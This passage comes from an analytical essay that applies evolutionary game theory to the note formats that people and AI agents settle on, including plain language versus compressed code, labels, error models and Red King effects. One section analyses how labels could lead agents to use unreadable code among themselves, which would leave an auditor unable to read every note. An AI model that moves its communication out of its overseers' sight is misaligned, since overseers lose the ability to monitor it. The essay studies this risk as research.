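Networks can also make separation more likely. *Heterogeneity in Preferences and Behavior in Threshold Models* (Neary and Newton, 2017) identifies a class of networks on which players who rank the actions differently nearly always end up acting differently, provided the network is large enough. It hardly matters how weak their preferences are. An organisation with this kind of network could have two note formats even if neither people nor agents cared much which one they used.

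*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that different attitudes to risk can split a population between conventions even when its members have the same payoffs and agree on the best outcome. This can happen in Game 1 if some players are risk-neutral and the rest are bold, with a risk parameter of 1. If the bold players' share of the group is between their threshold of about 29% and the usual 2/3, they can keep using code while the others keep writing plainly. Under some conditions, such a split is the only outcome selected when errors are rare.

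### What labels do when both sides can use both formats

So far a player has had to treat all partners alike. *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition* (Rozzi, 2021) lets a player give up some payoff, before choosing an action, to learn which group its partner belongs to. A player that does so can use one action with its own group and another with outsiders. Labeling AI agents or people reduces the payoff a player must give up to learn this.

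When labels showing who is human and who is an agent are freely available, the format can differ between meetings among humans, meetings among agents and meetings between the two. In the long run, each group uses its preferred format internally, and a single convention takes hold between the groups. Which one depends on the groups' sizes and the strength of their preferences. Suppose humans prefer plain writing and agents prefer code. If the two groups write plainly to each other, code becomes the agents' best reply when a third of the humans mistakenly send it. If they use code with each other, plain writing becomes the humans' best reply when a quarter of the agents mistakenly send it. In a large population, code is therefore harder to dislodge when a quarter of the agents outnumber a third of the humans, which happens once agents make up more than 4/7 of the population, or about 57%.

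A small group with a strong preference can prevail over a larger group with a weaker one. In one of Rozzi's examples, a group of five gets a payoff of 15 from its favourite convention and 3 from the alternative, while a group of ten gets 10 from its favourite and 8 from the alternative. The smaller group's favourite becomes the convention for meetings between the two groups.

Without labels, the dividing line in Game 2 was 14 agents out of 24, about 58%, or 16 out of 24 if players revise at different times. Labels therefore either leave the line about where it was or move it in the agents' favour. They have a larger effect on how members of each side write to one another. With 12 humans and 12 agents, everyone writes plainly in the long run if there are no labels, but with free labels the agents write code to one another. The agents' average payoff rises from 1 to 1.48 and the humans still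 get 3, so no player loses. But 66 of the 276 possible pairs, nearly a quarter, now communicate in code, so an auditor can no longer read every note. A label introduced for transparency could therefore make a system harder to oversee.

With 17 agents and 7 humans, the humans are the ones who benefit from labels. Everyone would use code without them, but labels let the humans write plainly to one another, which raises their average payoff from 1 to 1.52.

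A label showing whether a reader is a person or an AI system is useful only to the side that adapts. If the convention between the two sides is plain writing, people write plainly to everybody, so a label telling them that they are dealing with an AI system would not change their choice of format. A label telling agents that the reader is a person would change theirs, because agents use code with one another. If the convention between the sides is code, humans need to recognise agents instead. When agents are the side that adapts, they would also have to act on what the label tells them. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tests something close to this by checking whether models play differently when told that their opponents are "like you".

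The long-run outcome also depends on the cost of learning the partner's group. If the cost is very low, the outcome is the same as when learning is free. If it is very high, nobody learns the partner's group and the players are back in Neary's game. Separation can survive only if the cost is higher than what either side would gain by matching the other. With 12 humans and 12 agents, a player meets the other side in 12 of 23 meetings and would get a payoff of 1 from matching in each, so the cost has to exceed about 0.52 per meeting. For intermediate costs, Rozzi rules out separation in the long run but leaves open whether players use labels or settle on one format for everybody.

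Rozzi's formula for high costs puts the dividing line in a large Game 2 population at 7/12, or 14 out of 24. This is probably too low for Rozzi's model, because players there revise at random times and could take the shortcuts that moved the line to 16. The proof doesn't count those shortcuts.

Even a label that is very easy to check may have no effect at first. Where everyone already writes plainly, nobody has a reason to check who a partner is, so the uniform convention remains an equilibrium if checking takes any effort at all. The agents start using code among themselves only after a run of errors. The theory predicts that this will happen eventually, but someone who looked for an effect in the first few weeks could easily miss it.

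### When the two sides have different options

Rozzi's players can all use both actions, so a player who knows its partner's group can always match it. In *Coordination and Culture*, an Oxford discussion paper, Carvalho (2010) considers groups whose members rule some actions out. In his example, two friends want to meet. One is an atheist who would go to a bar or a café but never a church, and the other is a teetotaller who would go to a café or a church but never a bar, so they can meet only at the café. If the atheist likes bars best and the teetotaller likes church best, each may keep going to their favourite place alone, even though both would rather be together in the café.

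Players in this model can freely see which group another player belongs to. Each player looks at a sample of past encounters between the two groups, estimates what the other side is likely to do, and chooses the best reply from the actions it allows itself. After enough failed meetings in a row, every sample shows the other side never using a shared option. Each player then correctly expects no chance of a match and picks its favourite, which adds another failure to the record.

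Carvalho proves that, without errors, the groups can fail to coordinate forever if they share at least one option but no member of either group likes a shared option best. A convention can also last forever under these conditions, so which one occurs depends on history. Permanent failure is impossible if at least one member of either group likes a shared option best and players sample no more than half of the record. That member keeps choosing the shared option even when a match seems impossible, and eventually the other group's samples contain enough of these choices to make the option worth trying.

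The same thing could happen with note formats. Suppose agents can write code or fill in a structured form, while people can write plain language or fill in the form. A match is worth 10 to each player, and using its favourite format is worth 6, whether or not the partner can read it. If both use the form, each gets 10. If each sticks to its favourite, each gets 6. Suppose also that players occasionally make errors and look at ten past encounters when choosing a format. It then takes six errors to move them from their favourites to the form, but only four to move them back. In the long run, the agents and the people nearly always send each other notes that the other side can't use. In symmetric cases with large samples, this happens whenever using one's favourite format is worth more than half as much as a match.

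Labels don't help here because the players can already see who they are dealing with. In this example, cutting the advantage of the favourite formats from 6 to 3 would help, because leaving the form would then take seven errors and returning to it only three. Adding a few agents whose own favourite is the form would also help.

The outcome is different when only one side is restricted. If people can use only plain language and agents can use both formats, the two can match only in plain language, and agents that can recognise a person will learn to use it. Carvalho describes this kind of restriction as a commitment because it obliges the more flexible group to conform, which can leave the restricted group better off than if it had kept its options open. In Carvalho's model with two actions, when players can choose their group, the flexible group always survives alongside exactly one restricted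 group, the one that insists on the action flexible players don't use among themselves. Flexible agents that write code to one another could coexist in this way with people who read only plain language, and every meeting between them would succeed, provided the agents can tell which readers are people.

Restrictions on the AI side work the same way. If an agent's interface accepts only code, people who have a decoding tool will have to use it, and those without one will share no format with the agent, regardless of any label.

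## How the pattern of errors changes the outcome

The error counts for Games 1 and 2 assume that every error is equally likely, whoever makes it and whatever the rest of the group is doing. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the error rate vary with the state of the group. They proved that, for any convention that would last forever without errors, there are arbitrarily small error rates under which the group spends nearly all its time at that convention. Other rates can produce any division of time between such conventions. A prediction about which convention lasts therefore depends partly on how people and AI agents err.

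### Error rates that depend on the state

Bergin and Lipman's example closely resembles Game 1. Two players get 8 each if they both choose the first action and 6 each if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player using the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. When the error rate is the same in every state, a large group spends nearly all its time at the convention that pays 6. But the error rate could instead be ε where the group is drifting towards that convention and ε^a where it is drifting towards the one that pays 8. A large group then spends nearly all its time at the convention that pays 8 if a is greater than 3/2.

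In Game 1 with 24 players, a has to exceed 2, because leaving all-plain takes 16 errors and leaving all-compressed takes 8. Suppose players err 10% of the time when plain is the best reply. The group then spends more time at all-compressed than at all-plain if players err less than about 1.2% of the time when compressed is the best reply. If they err 1% of the time, the group spends about five times as long at all-compressed as at all-plain.

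If both rates then fall to a tenth, to 1% and 0.1%, the odds shift to about 86 million to 1 in favor of plain. Code users still err a tenth as often as plain writers, but a fixed ratio matters less as errors become rarer. Bergin and Lipman point out that, in the standard models, multiplying the error rates by constants never changes which conventions are stochastically stable. At error rates of several per cent, these constants can still determine which convention a group uses most of the time.

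Error rates may be unequal for several reasons, which favor different conventions. If errors are really experiments, players should experiment less when they are doing well, which would protect the compressed convention because it yields 5 instead of 4. If players take more care when a mistake would lose them more, plain is better protected, because a lone deviator loses 4 by leaving all-plain and only 2 by leaving all-compressed. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull built a model of the second kind, in which avoiding errors takes effort, and found lower error rates at the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this result to the players' attention to payoff losses, not to the effort of avoiding errors. Error rates may also fall with experience. Lawrence Blume showed that if players err less and less in states they have visited often, several long-run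 outcomes are again possible, since whichever convention the group follows early on becomes harder to leave.

### When costly errors are rarer

Logit choice is the usual way to model errors that are less likely when they lose the player more payoff. A player picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η is the noise level. When η is large, the choice is close to random, and when η is near zero, the player almost always picks the best reply.

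In Game 1, logit errors strengthen the plain convention. With 24 players revising one at a time, the long-run odds for all-plain over all-compressed are e^(24/η), or about 163,000 to 1 if η is 2. At that value, a player errs 12% of the time when everyone else writes plainly and 27% when everyone else uses compressed code. Leaving all-plain takes twice as many errors as leaving all-compressed, and each of those errors reduces the player's payoff by more on average.

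An LLM picks each token by a rule of the same form, with temperature in place of η. But the rule uses the model's own scores for the possible tokens, so an agent makes logit errors in the economic sense only if those scores track the payoffs. An agent with a strong learned habit of writing English could have a very low error rate under the plain convention for reasons unrelated to the payoff from a compressed note.

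In Game 2, humans and AI agents lose different amounts when they depart from the convention. When everyone writes plainly, a human who tries code loses 3 and an AI agent who does so loses 1. When everyone uses code, a human who tries plain writing loses 1 and an agent loses 2. Under logit choice, most errors therefore come from the side that likes the current convention less, even though nobody is trying to change it.

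### Errors in a preferred direction

Some departures from a convention are attempts to replace it. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) restricts errors to actions that would leave the player better off if enough others adopted them. The people who would gain from a change then have to bring it about. When errors are undirected, a convention usually falls because of mistakes by the side that benefits from it. In Young's marriage example, wives who own everything lose their advantage when enough of them propose something else by accident.

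Whether errors are uniform or intentional can change which convention lasts. In one example, two groups can settle on contracts that pay them 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. Uniform errors select the middle contract. The 5 and 60 contract is fragile because the group that gets 5 will try for 36 once about 12% of the other group mistakenly offer it. If errors are intentional, nobody who is getting 60 makes that offer. To get more, the poorer group has to hold out for 12, and the richer group gives in only when three quarters of the poorer group do so. The 5 and 60 contract then becomes stochastically stable.

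*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) uses this idea to explain how conventions that are both unequal and inefficient can last for a very long time. One example of a durable unequal convention is the distinction between "tu" and "vous" and its counterparts in other languages. According to *The Evolution of Egalitarian Sociolinguistic Conventions* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2017), it was the norm in many Indo-European languages for at least 500 years, although egalitarians repeatedly challenged it.

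In a 2017 draft of the paper on unequal conventions, members of a rich group and a poor group meet only each other. Players err towards the convention they prefer with probability ε and away from it with probability ε^ι, where ι measures how intentional errors are. When ι is 1, errors are undirected. As ι grows, errors away from the preferred convention become very rare. An unequal convention that is not risk-dominant can be stochastically stable only if errors are intentional enough and the poor are numerous enough or err rarely enough.

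Suppose an equal convention pays everyone 4, while an unequal one pays the rich 6 and the poor 1, which is a lower total. With fully intentional errors, it takes 60% of the poor to end the unequal convention and 80% of the rich to bring it back. With ten people on each side, ending it takes 6 errors and restoring it takes 8, so the equal convention lasts. With 20 poor and 10 rich, ending it takes 12 errors and restoring it still takes 8, so the unequal convention lasts. Being more numerous hurts the poor here because independent errors are less likely to reach 60% of a large group than of a small one. With undirected errors, larger groups have the advantage because they rarely abandon the convention they prefer by accident.

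In Game 2, members of the same side also meet one another, and intentional errors mostly favour separation. With 12 humans and 12 AI agents, it takes only 8 agents trying code to bring about separation when everyone uses plain language, or 6 humans trying plain language when everyone uses compressed code. Once each side is using its own favourite, no one has a better action to hold out for, so separation is permanent if errors are fully intentional.

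Partly intentional errors can have the same effect. With the exponent ι, the smallest totals for rooted trees are 6 + 4ι for all-plain, 8 + 6ι for all-compressed and 14 for separation. Errors therefore select all-plain when ι is below 2 and separation when it is above 2. Humans and agents in this group would both earn more if everyone wrote plainly, so both end up worse off when each side's errors favour the convention it prefers.

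The direction of errors can also interact with how much they lose whoever makes them. Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, study two equally large groups that must agree on how to divide a gain and get nothing if they disagree. Each of the four combinations of direction and loss leads to a different division.

| | Errors in any direction | Errors only towards a better deal |
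|---|---|---|
| All errors equally likely | Each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get | The product of the two payoffs is as large as possible |
| Costly errors rarer | A new solution, under which a side can lose by having a higher best possible payoff | Both sides get the same payoff |

The equal division in the last cell requires no concern for fairness. Whichever side gets less has less to lose by holding out for more, so unequal divisions attract more challenges. The finding that intentional errors preserve inequality rests on different assumptions, namely that the groups differ in size or error rate and that the errors are not logit errors.

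### Attitudes to risk

Players may also differ from the standard model in what they consider a best reply. The measure that Mohammadi and colleagues use in place of the average payoff is the entropic risk measure of an uncertain payoff R:

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

Here E is the average over possible partners. For small β, the measure is roughly the ordinary average payoff plus β/2 times the variance of the payoff, and it approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero.

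In Game 1, a compressed note earns 5 or 0, and a plain note earns 3 or 4. For any given mix of partners, the variance is 25 times larger for code, so a taste for risk helps code far more than it helps plain. Setting the two risk-adjusted payoffs equal gives the share of code users at which a player is indifferent:

x* = (e^(4β) − 1) / (e^(5β) − e^(3β) + e^(4β) − 1)

| β | Share of code users needed | Errors to leave all-plain | Errors to leave all-compressed |
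|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 86% | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 67% | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 11 | 13 |
| 1 | 29% | 7 | 17 |

The error counts are for 24 players. For large groups with uniform errors, the changeover comes at a β of about 0.38, where x* crosses one half. This value depends on the payoff units, so doubling every payoff in Game 1 would move the changeover to 0.19.

The outcome also depends on how players err. Under logit choice, players make an error less often the more payoff it loses them. The long-run convention then depends on the gap between the two risk-adjusted payoffs, averaged over all shares of code users from 0 to 1, and it changes at a β of about 0.57. A group whose players all have a β of 0.5 would settle on code in the long run if all errors were equally likely, but on plain under logit choice. Anyone setting an agent's attitude to risk in order to steer a group would need to know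 which kind of errors its members make.

### How people err in experiments

To test this, Lim and Neary had 240 students in Hong Kong play the Language Game in twelve sessions, four for each of three versions. More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. The design encouraged this, since participants saw only the previous round's totals and their own payoff, and had ten seconds to choose for most of the session. Still, errors were frequent enough that every session moved between conventions, or in and out of separation, at least 5 times, and one did so 27 times.

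The errors were not uniform. People deviated from the best reply between 1% and 9% of the time, depending on the version and the group, when it was their own group's favourite, and between 13% and 79% of the time when it was the other group's. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for those who had just given the best reply. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current state. Deviations also became rarer over the session.

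The errors also did not fit the logit rule, in which the chance of a deviation depends on the difference between its payoff and the payoff from the best reply. People deviated less when the best reply had a higher payoff, but the payoff from the deviation itself had no clear effect. This distinction is hard to see near a convention in this game, because a lone deviator earns almost nothing, so the loss from deviating nearly equals the payoff from the best reply.

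In one version, fifteen people slightly preferred one action (0.58 against 0.42 for a match), and five strongly preferred the other (0.80 against 0.20). Uniform errors select the majority's favourite in the long run, logit errors select the minority's, and fully intentional errors select separation. The groups eventually converged on the majority's favourite, and in the other two versions they also converged on the convention that uniform errors select. This is weak support for uniform errors, because 200 rounds is not a long run and a single error by a minority member can move a group in the first version from separation to the majority's favourite.

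The deviation rates suggest a good deal of intention. They form six pairs, one for each group's favourite in each version. If the lower rate in a pair equals the higher one raised to the power ι, ι ranges from 1.3 to 12.6. It is above 2 in five of the six pairs, which is enough to select separation in Game 2 with 12 humans and 12 AI agents that err in the same way. But the estimates vary too widely to show that the rates are related by a power rather than a constant multiple. Lim and Neary's groups also never spent as much time separated as the intentional model predicts.

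With only two actions, it is hard to tell whether someone deviates to get a better deal or for some other reason, so Hwang, Lim and colleagues gave 100 people a game with five actions. Of 1,012 deviations, 844 were towards an action that would have paid the player at least as much if the other side had matched it. Deviations were also more common when the best reply paid little. They conclude that an equal division is the most likely long-run norm of the four. But in three of the five sessions, players settled on the division with the largest product of payoffs, and in only one did they settle on the equal division. Participants in these sessions did not know what the other side earned. In three pilot sessions where they did, everyone settled on the equal division within a few rounds, perhaps because they already held a norm of fairness.

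### When only the humans err

Suppose that the 12 AI agents in Game 2 always give the best reply and that the 12 humans sometimes err in either direction. All-plain then disappears in the long run, although it was the stochastically stable outcome when both groups had equal error rates.

Eight errors can still move the group from all-plain to separation, but humans now have to make all of them. Returning to all-plain would require the number of code users to fall from 12 to 8, which takes 4 errors by agents. Human errors can't contribute because the humans already write plainly, and an error means using code. Six human errors move the group from separation to all-compressed, and another 6 human errors move it back. The group ends up spending half its time in each of these two states and never returns to all-plain.

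This result holds for any positive rate of human error and does not rely on a limit. It holds for every group of 24 with 9 to 16 error-free agents, because even if all the humans write plainly, enough code users remain to keep the agents on code. With 17 or more agents, there are too few humans to make the 8 errors, so a group that starts at all-plain stays there. The result also holds if players revise one at a time, although all-plain may then lead straight to all-compressed.

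The agents benefit from never making a concession by accident. If the agents erred and the humans never did, the humans' favourite convention would survive, since leaving all-plain would take 8 errors by agents and returning to it from separation would take only 4. The agents lose this advantage if human errors are protests instead of slips. Humans whose errors are fully intentional never leave all-plain, so a group that starts with that convention keeps it.

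Even undirected slips may take a very long time to end all-plain. In Lim and Neary's experiment, when a group's own favourite was the best reply, its members deviated from it at most 9.4% of the time. If each human errs at that rate, 8 or more of the 12 err in the same round about once in 470,000 rounds. This estimate assumes that people err independently, but a confusing instruction or new software could easily make them err together.

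### How LLM agents err

Real LLM agents make many errors. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared LLMs with people in a game called Group Binary Search. In each of up to 15 rounds, 2 to 17 players each submit a number without communicating, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. All players then learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

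When told the size of the miss, people corrected for about 77% of it on average. The LLM groups corrected for about 139%, so they tended to overshoot and then swing back. They also kept changing their numbers when the sum was close to the target. In games with numerical feedback, 4% of human players in small groups and 19% in groups of 10 or more kept the same number for the entire game. No LLM agent did so in the main comparison. People got faster over successive games, while most LLM groups did not.

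A player who keeps the same number makes it easier for the others to adjust theirs. Maini and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep its number more often, and could raise its probability of doing so from near zero to almost 100%. Groups with intermediate probabilities often solved the most games, since nobody corrects the sum if every player keeps the same number.

The study does not provide an error rate for Games 1 and 2, because its players have to complement each other instead of matching, and a changed number can be a sensible reply to a miss. The models in the main comparison were DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The study does show that the deviations of LLM agents can have a pattern that none of the four error models captures. A group that overreacts to its own last result could repeatedly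 abandon a convention without any one agent behaving randomly.

### Copies that err together

The study also found that agents running on the same model often behaved alike and sometimes submitted identical numbers. Maini and colleagues say this is because the agents all sample from one model with the same task description, history and feedback. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), the agents in a system often run on the same model, with separate contexts and no shared memory.

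Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Three copies of a model judged the same teammate. With Claude models, all three were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. Sharing a transcript explained only part of the effect.

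Mixing models from different companies may help less than hoped. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or have features in common. More accurate models could therefore make fewer errors but share more of the ones they make.

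These studies measured wrong answers, not departures from an established convention. The inference that copies would also abandon a convention together is plausible when a shared prompt, a misleading log entry or a model update affects all of them at once. Separate contexts and random sampling make this less likely.

If copies do err together, counting errors player by player no longer works. When eight players each err 1% of the time, they all err at once in one of 10^16 tries if their errors are independent, but in one of 100 if they are copies that always err together. Newton's theorems on mixed groups do not cover this case either, because they apply only when players who revise at the same time choose independently.

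Perfectly shared errors make a convention easier to leave, but they do not always change which one lasts. Suppose 8 of the 24 players in Game 1 are copies that revise together, and their joint error counts as one. Leaving all-plain then takes 9 errors instead of 16, and leaving all-compressed takes 1 instead of 8. The gap is still 8, so plain is still strongly favored in the long run, and a group that uses compressed will not keep it for long. With 12 copies, leaving all-plain takes 5 errors and leaving all-compressed takes 1. With 16 copies, leaving either takes 1 error, and both conventions are stochastically stable.

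In Game 2, shared errors keep the group from settling on the convention the agents prefer. If all 12 agents are copies that err together in either direction, one joint error moves the group from all-plain to separation, and another moves it back. One joint error also ends all-compressed, because the humans return to plain when half the group does. Getting back to all-compressed from separation still takes 6 independent human errors. The group therefore spends nearly all its time in all-plain or separation, whereas 12 agents that never erred would have kept it out of all-plain permanently.

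## How memory, speed and persistence decide who gains

People and AI agents differ in how much of the past they consult and how fast they act on it. Two well-known models show how such differences can affect who gains. In Young (1993), *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, the side that looks at more past encounters gets the larger share. In Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), *The Red King Effect*, the side that adapts more slowly is likely to get it. These results can be compatible, even though the first seems to reward good learners and the second bad ones, because a long memory is itself a reason to adapt slowly.

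### Longer memories, larger shares

In Young's model, a member of one side meets a member of the other, and each demands a share of something valuable. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Each player looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and, apart from occasional errors, makes the demand that would have earned the most against that sample. Any division that leaves nothing over can become a convention, because once everyone has followed it for long enough, every sample shows the same demand.

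Suppose humans and AI agents divide 100 points in steps of five, and the convention gives each side 50. Humans look at 10 past demands and agents at 30. If a share p of an agent's sample shows humans asking for 55, the agent earns 50(1 − p) on average if it still asks for 50, and a certain 45 if it asks for 45. It may therefore give way once p reaches 10%, which takes three mistaken demands by humans. A human may also give way at 10%, but that takes only one mistaken demand by an agent, so the equal division is much more likely to shift in the agents' favour. When agents get 75 and humans 25, either side gives way after two errors by the other, so the pressure is equal in both directions.

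Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, restates the general result. The stochastically stable division is close to the one that maximises

u(x)^a · v(1 − x)^b

Here x is the first side's share, u and v measure how much each side values its share, and a and b are the two sample sizes. This is the generalised Nash bargaining solution, with sample size in place of bargaining power. If both sides value points in proportion to their number, the first side gets a/(a + b), so the agents get 30/40, or 75%. The result holds only with fine steps and large samples. With samples as small as 10 and 30, rounding to whole errors makes the neighbouring divisions about equally stable.

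Caution has the same effect as a short memory. If humans valued their share by its square root, so that each extra point mattered less than the last, their exponent would fall from 10 to 5 and the agents would get 86%.

When members of one side have different amounts of memory, the member with the smallest sample determines how well the whole side does in Young's model, because it is the one whose behaviour is easiest to change (O'Connor 2017, *The Cultural Red King Effect*). A fleet of agents with long logs would lose its advantage if one of them read only the last ten entries. O'Connor also describes work by Edoardo Gallo, who replaced memory with network connections. In his model, players hear about past demands from their neighbours, and the side with fewer connections gets less. Gallo found the same tendency in an experiment with people.

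In Agastya's version, when the demands leave something over, the two sides compete for the remainder and the more persistent side takes more of it. But that side ends up with less in the long run, because a player who can recover most of what it gives up loses little by lowering its demand. Fewer errors are therefore enough to make it lower its demand. If agents recovered two thirds of any remainder and humans none of it, the agents' weight would fall from 30 to 10, and the division would be equal again.

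### When the slower side gains

Bergstrom and Lachmann found that when two species both gain from cooperating but prefer different arrangements, evolving slowly can be an advantage. This contrasts with what biologists call the "Red Queen", the idea that species must evolve fast to keep up with their parasites and rivals. Bergstrom and Lachmann write that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species". O'Connor compares this to Thomas Schelling's advice for winning a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, which forces the other driver to do so.

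Game 2 can show how speed matters. Suppose that humans and agents send notes only to each other, and that formats spread by replicator dynamics, under which a format gains users in proportion to how much better than average it does. Let x be the share of humans who use code and y the share of agents who do. Then

dx/dt = r_h · x(1 − x)(4y − 3)

dy/dt = r_a · y(1 − y)(3x − 1)

where r_h and r_a are the speeds at which humans and agents adapt. The humans' threshold is still 3/4 and the agents' is still 1/3, but each now refers to the share of code users on the other side.

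Suppose most humans and most agents start with the convention they prefer, so that 10% of humans and 90% of agents use code and the rest write plainly. Both sides then have a reason to switch. If the agents' share using code falls below 3/4 first, the humans go back to plain writing and everyone ends up writing plainly. If the humans' share passes 1/3 first, everyone ends up using code. When both sides adapt at the same speed, everyone ends up writing plainly. Code wins only if the agents adapt at less than about 61% of the humans' speed.

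The advantage reverses if each side starts with the convention the other prefers. When 90% of humans and 10% of agents start out using code, humans have a reason to return to plain writing and agents have a reason to take up code. The side that switches first gets the convention it prefers, and agents get code only if they adapt more than about 1.7 times as fast as humans.

A basin of attraction includes starting points of both kinds, so its size depends on which kind is more common.

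| Relative speed in Game 2 | Starting points that lead to code |
|---|---|
| Humans eight times as fast | 31% |
| Equal speeds | 41% |
| Agents eight times as fast | 56% |

Speed helps on average here, because the region where each side mostly uses the other's favourite is six times as large as the region where each mostly uses its own. However large the difference in speed, the share of starting points that lead to code stays between 25% and 67%, because points outside these two regions lead to the same outcome at any speed.

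*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes a case in which evolving slowly helps a species on average. Members of two species can be generous or selfish, and selfishness is the better strategy only while more than two thirds of the other species is generous. Both species therefore have a reason to become generous from most contested starting points. The faster species becomes generous first, which lets the slower one remain selfish. When both evolve at the same speed, each gets its preferred outcome from half of the starting points. A species that evolves eight times more slowly than its partner gets its preferred outcome from considerably more than half, though never more than two thirds.

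The payoffs determine which case applies. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which a convention pays 2 to the side that prefers it and 1 to the other. Both sides get nothing if each insists on its own favourite, and both get k if each adopts the other's. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower side has the larger basin when k is above 1, and the faster side has it when k is below 1. In Game 2, mismatched note formats are worthless whoever caused the mismatch, so k is 0.

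Other features can also reverse the effect. When Gokhale and Traulsen increased the number of players in each encounter from 2 to 20, selfishness was the better strategy for almost any mix of partners, and the faster species gained. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that a large enough collective reward for cooperating shifts the advantage back to the slower side, and that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift it in either direction.

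### Speed and sensitivity in the long run

All of this concerns where a population first settles. Veller and colleagues also studied finite populations in which rare mutations keep moving the two sides between conventions, and many of the short-run conclusions disappeared or reversed. If the two sides are otherwise alike and mutations are rare, a side neither gains nor loses in the long run by having shorter generations. It reaches conventions more often through its own changes, but it also abandons them more often, and the two effects cancel out. (Neary's finding that a group never loses by adapting more quickly also concerns the long run, but in a game whose players meet their own kind as well.)

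How strongly a side responds to payoffs still affects which side gains. When k is low, the side that responds more weakly loses in the short run but gains in the long run. When k is high, both results reverse. With 100 members on each side and a k of 0.8, raising one side's selection strength only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, reduced the odds of its preferred convention by 30%.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) pairs a noisy learner with one that responds eight times as strongly to payoffs. If only one player concedes, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither concedes, both get 0. When the noisy learner is the one conceding, it would lose only 0.1 by stopping, so it stops 45% of the time it reconsiders. The sensitive learner's best reply is then to concede. When the sensitive learner is the one conceding, the noisy learner would lose 0.5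 by conceding too, and does so only 27% of the time it reconsiders. The noisy learner therefore leaves the arrangement it dislikes more readily than the one it prefers, and earns more than its partner. In most prisoner's dilemmas, where conceding is never the best reply, the sensitive learner earns more.

A noisy learner can gain by making errors, and Young's long-memory player gains by not reacting to them, but both have trouble leaving a convention that favors them. O'Connor uses "reactivity" to connect Young's model to the Red King. A player with a large sample needs more evidence before changing its demand, so it adapts slowly even if it revises often. For example, an agent that rereads a log of 1,000 encounters before each message revises constantly but reacts very little to any one encounter.

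### How the smaller group ends up conceding

Group size alone can also make one group more reactive than another. The philosopher Justin Bruner noticed that when members of a small group and a large group meet at random, each member of the small group meets outsiders much more often than a member of the large group does. The small group therefore learns faster how to deal with the large one. If it first learns to make modest demands, the large group later learns to take advantage of this. Bruner called this the cultural Red King effect. It appears under several learning rules but not under simple best-reply dynamics, where both groups adapt at the same rate.

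O'Connor tested the idea in simulations where players with limited memories divide ten points by making a low, middle or high demand. When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, the smaller group was more likely to end up conceding. When it was 1 or 2, the effect reversed. The opening rounds explain much of this. If early demands are random, a demand for 4 always succeeds, while a demand for 6 succeeds a third of the time and earns 2 on average. When the low and high demands are 2 and 8, the high demand earns about 2.7 on average and the low demand earns 2, so fast learners start by asking for a lot.

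Two realistic additions, risk aversion and a tendency to make high demands of strangers, each returned the advantage to the larger group in cases where the smaller group had gained it. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, the majority's chance of ending up with the high demand rose from 20% to about 85% as this tendency grew stronger.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, looked for the effect in people. They ran 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory, with eight participants each. In each session, the software placed two people in a minority and six in a majority without telling them there were groups. Over 100 rounds, people met only members of the other group and asked for either 4 or 6 points out of 10. If both asked for 6, neither earned anything. Minority members played every round, and majority members played about 33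 rounds each.

The groups behaved almost identically in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20, minority members made the low demand 69% of the time and majority members 50% of the time. The minority made it more often in 9 of the 14 sessions, but the gap ranged from 92 percentage points in the predicted direction to 41 points in the opposite direction. The reported p-value of 0.04 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same averages would give about 0.08. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive because the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of this size. They had also removed the option of an equal split, which people usually like. The experiment is some evidence that the effect occurs in people, under conditions chosen to bring it out.

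By this reasoning, in an office with 90 people and 10 AI agents, the agents would adapt to the people, and with 10 people and 90 agents, the people would adapt to the agents. This assumes that everyone learns from their own encounters. Agents may instead share a log, and then the outcome depends on how the log works as well as on the number of agents. If the log holds the last 30 encounters across all 90 agents, it turns over 90 times as fast as a private log of the same length, and the agents become very reactive even though they are the majority. If it holds every encounter that has ever happened, one more hardly changes it.

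### The player who is harder to satisfy

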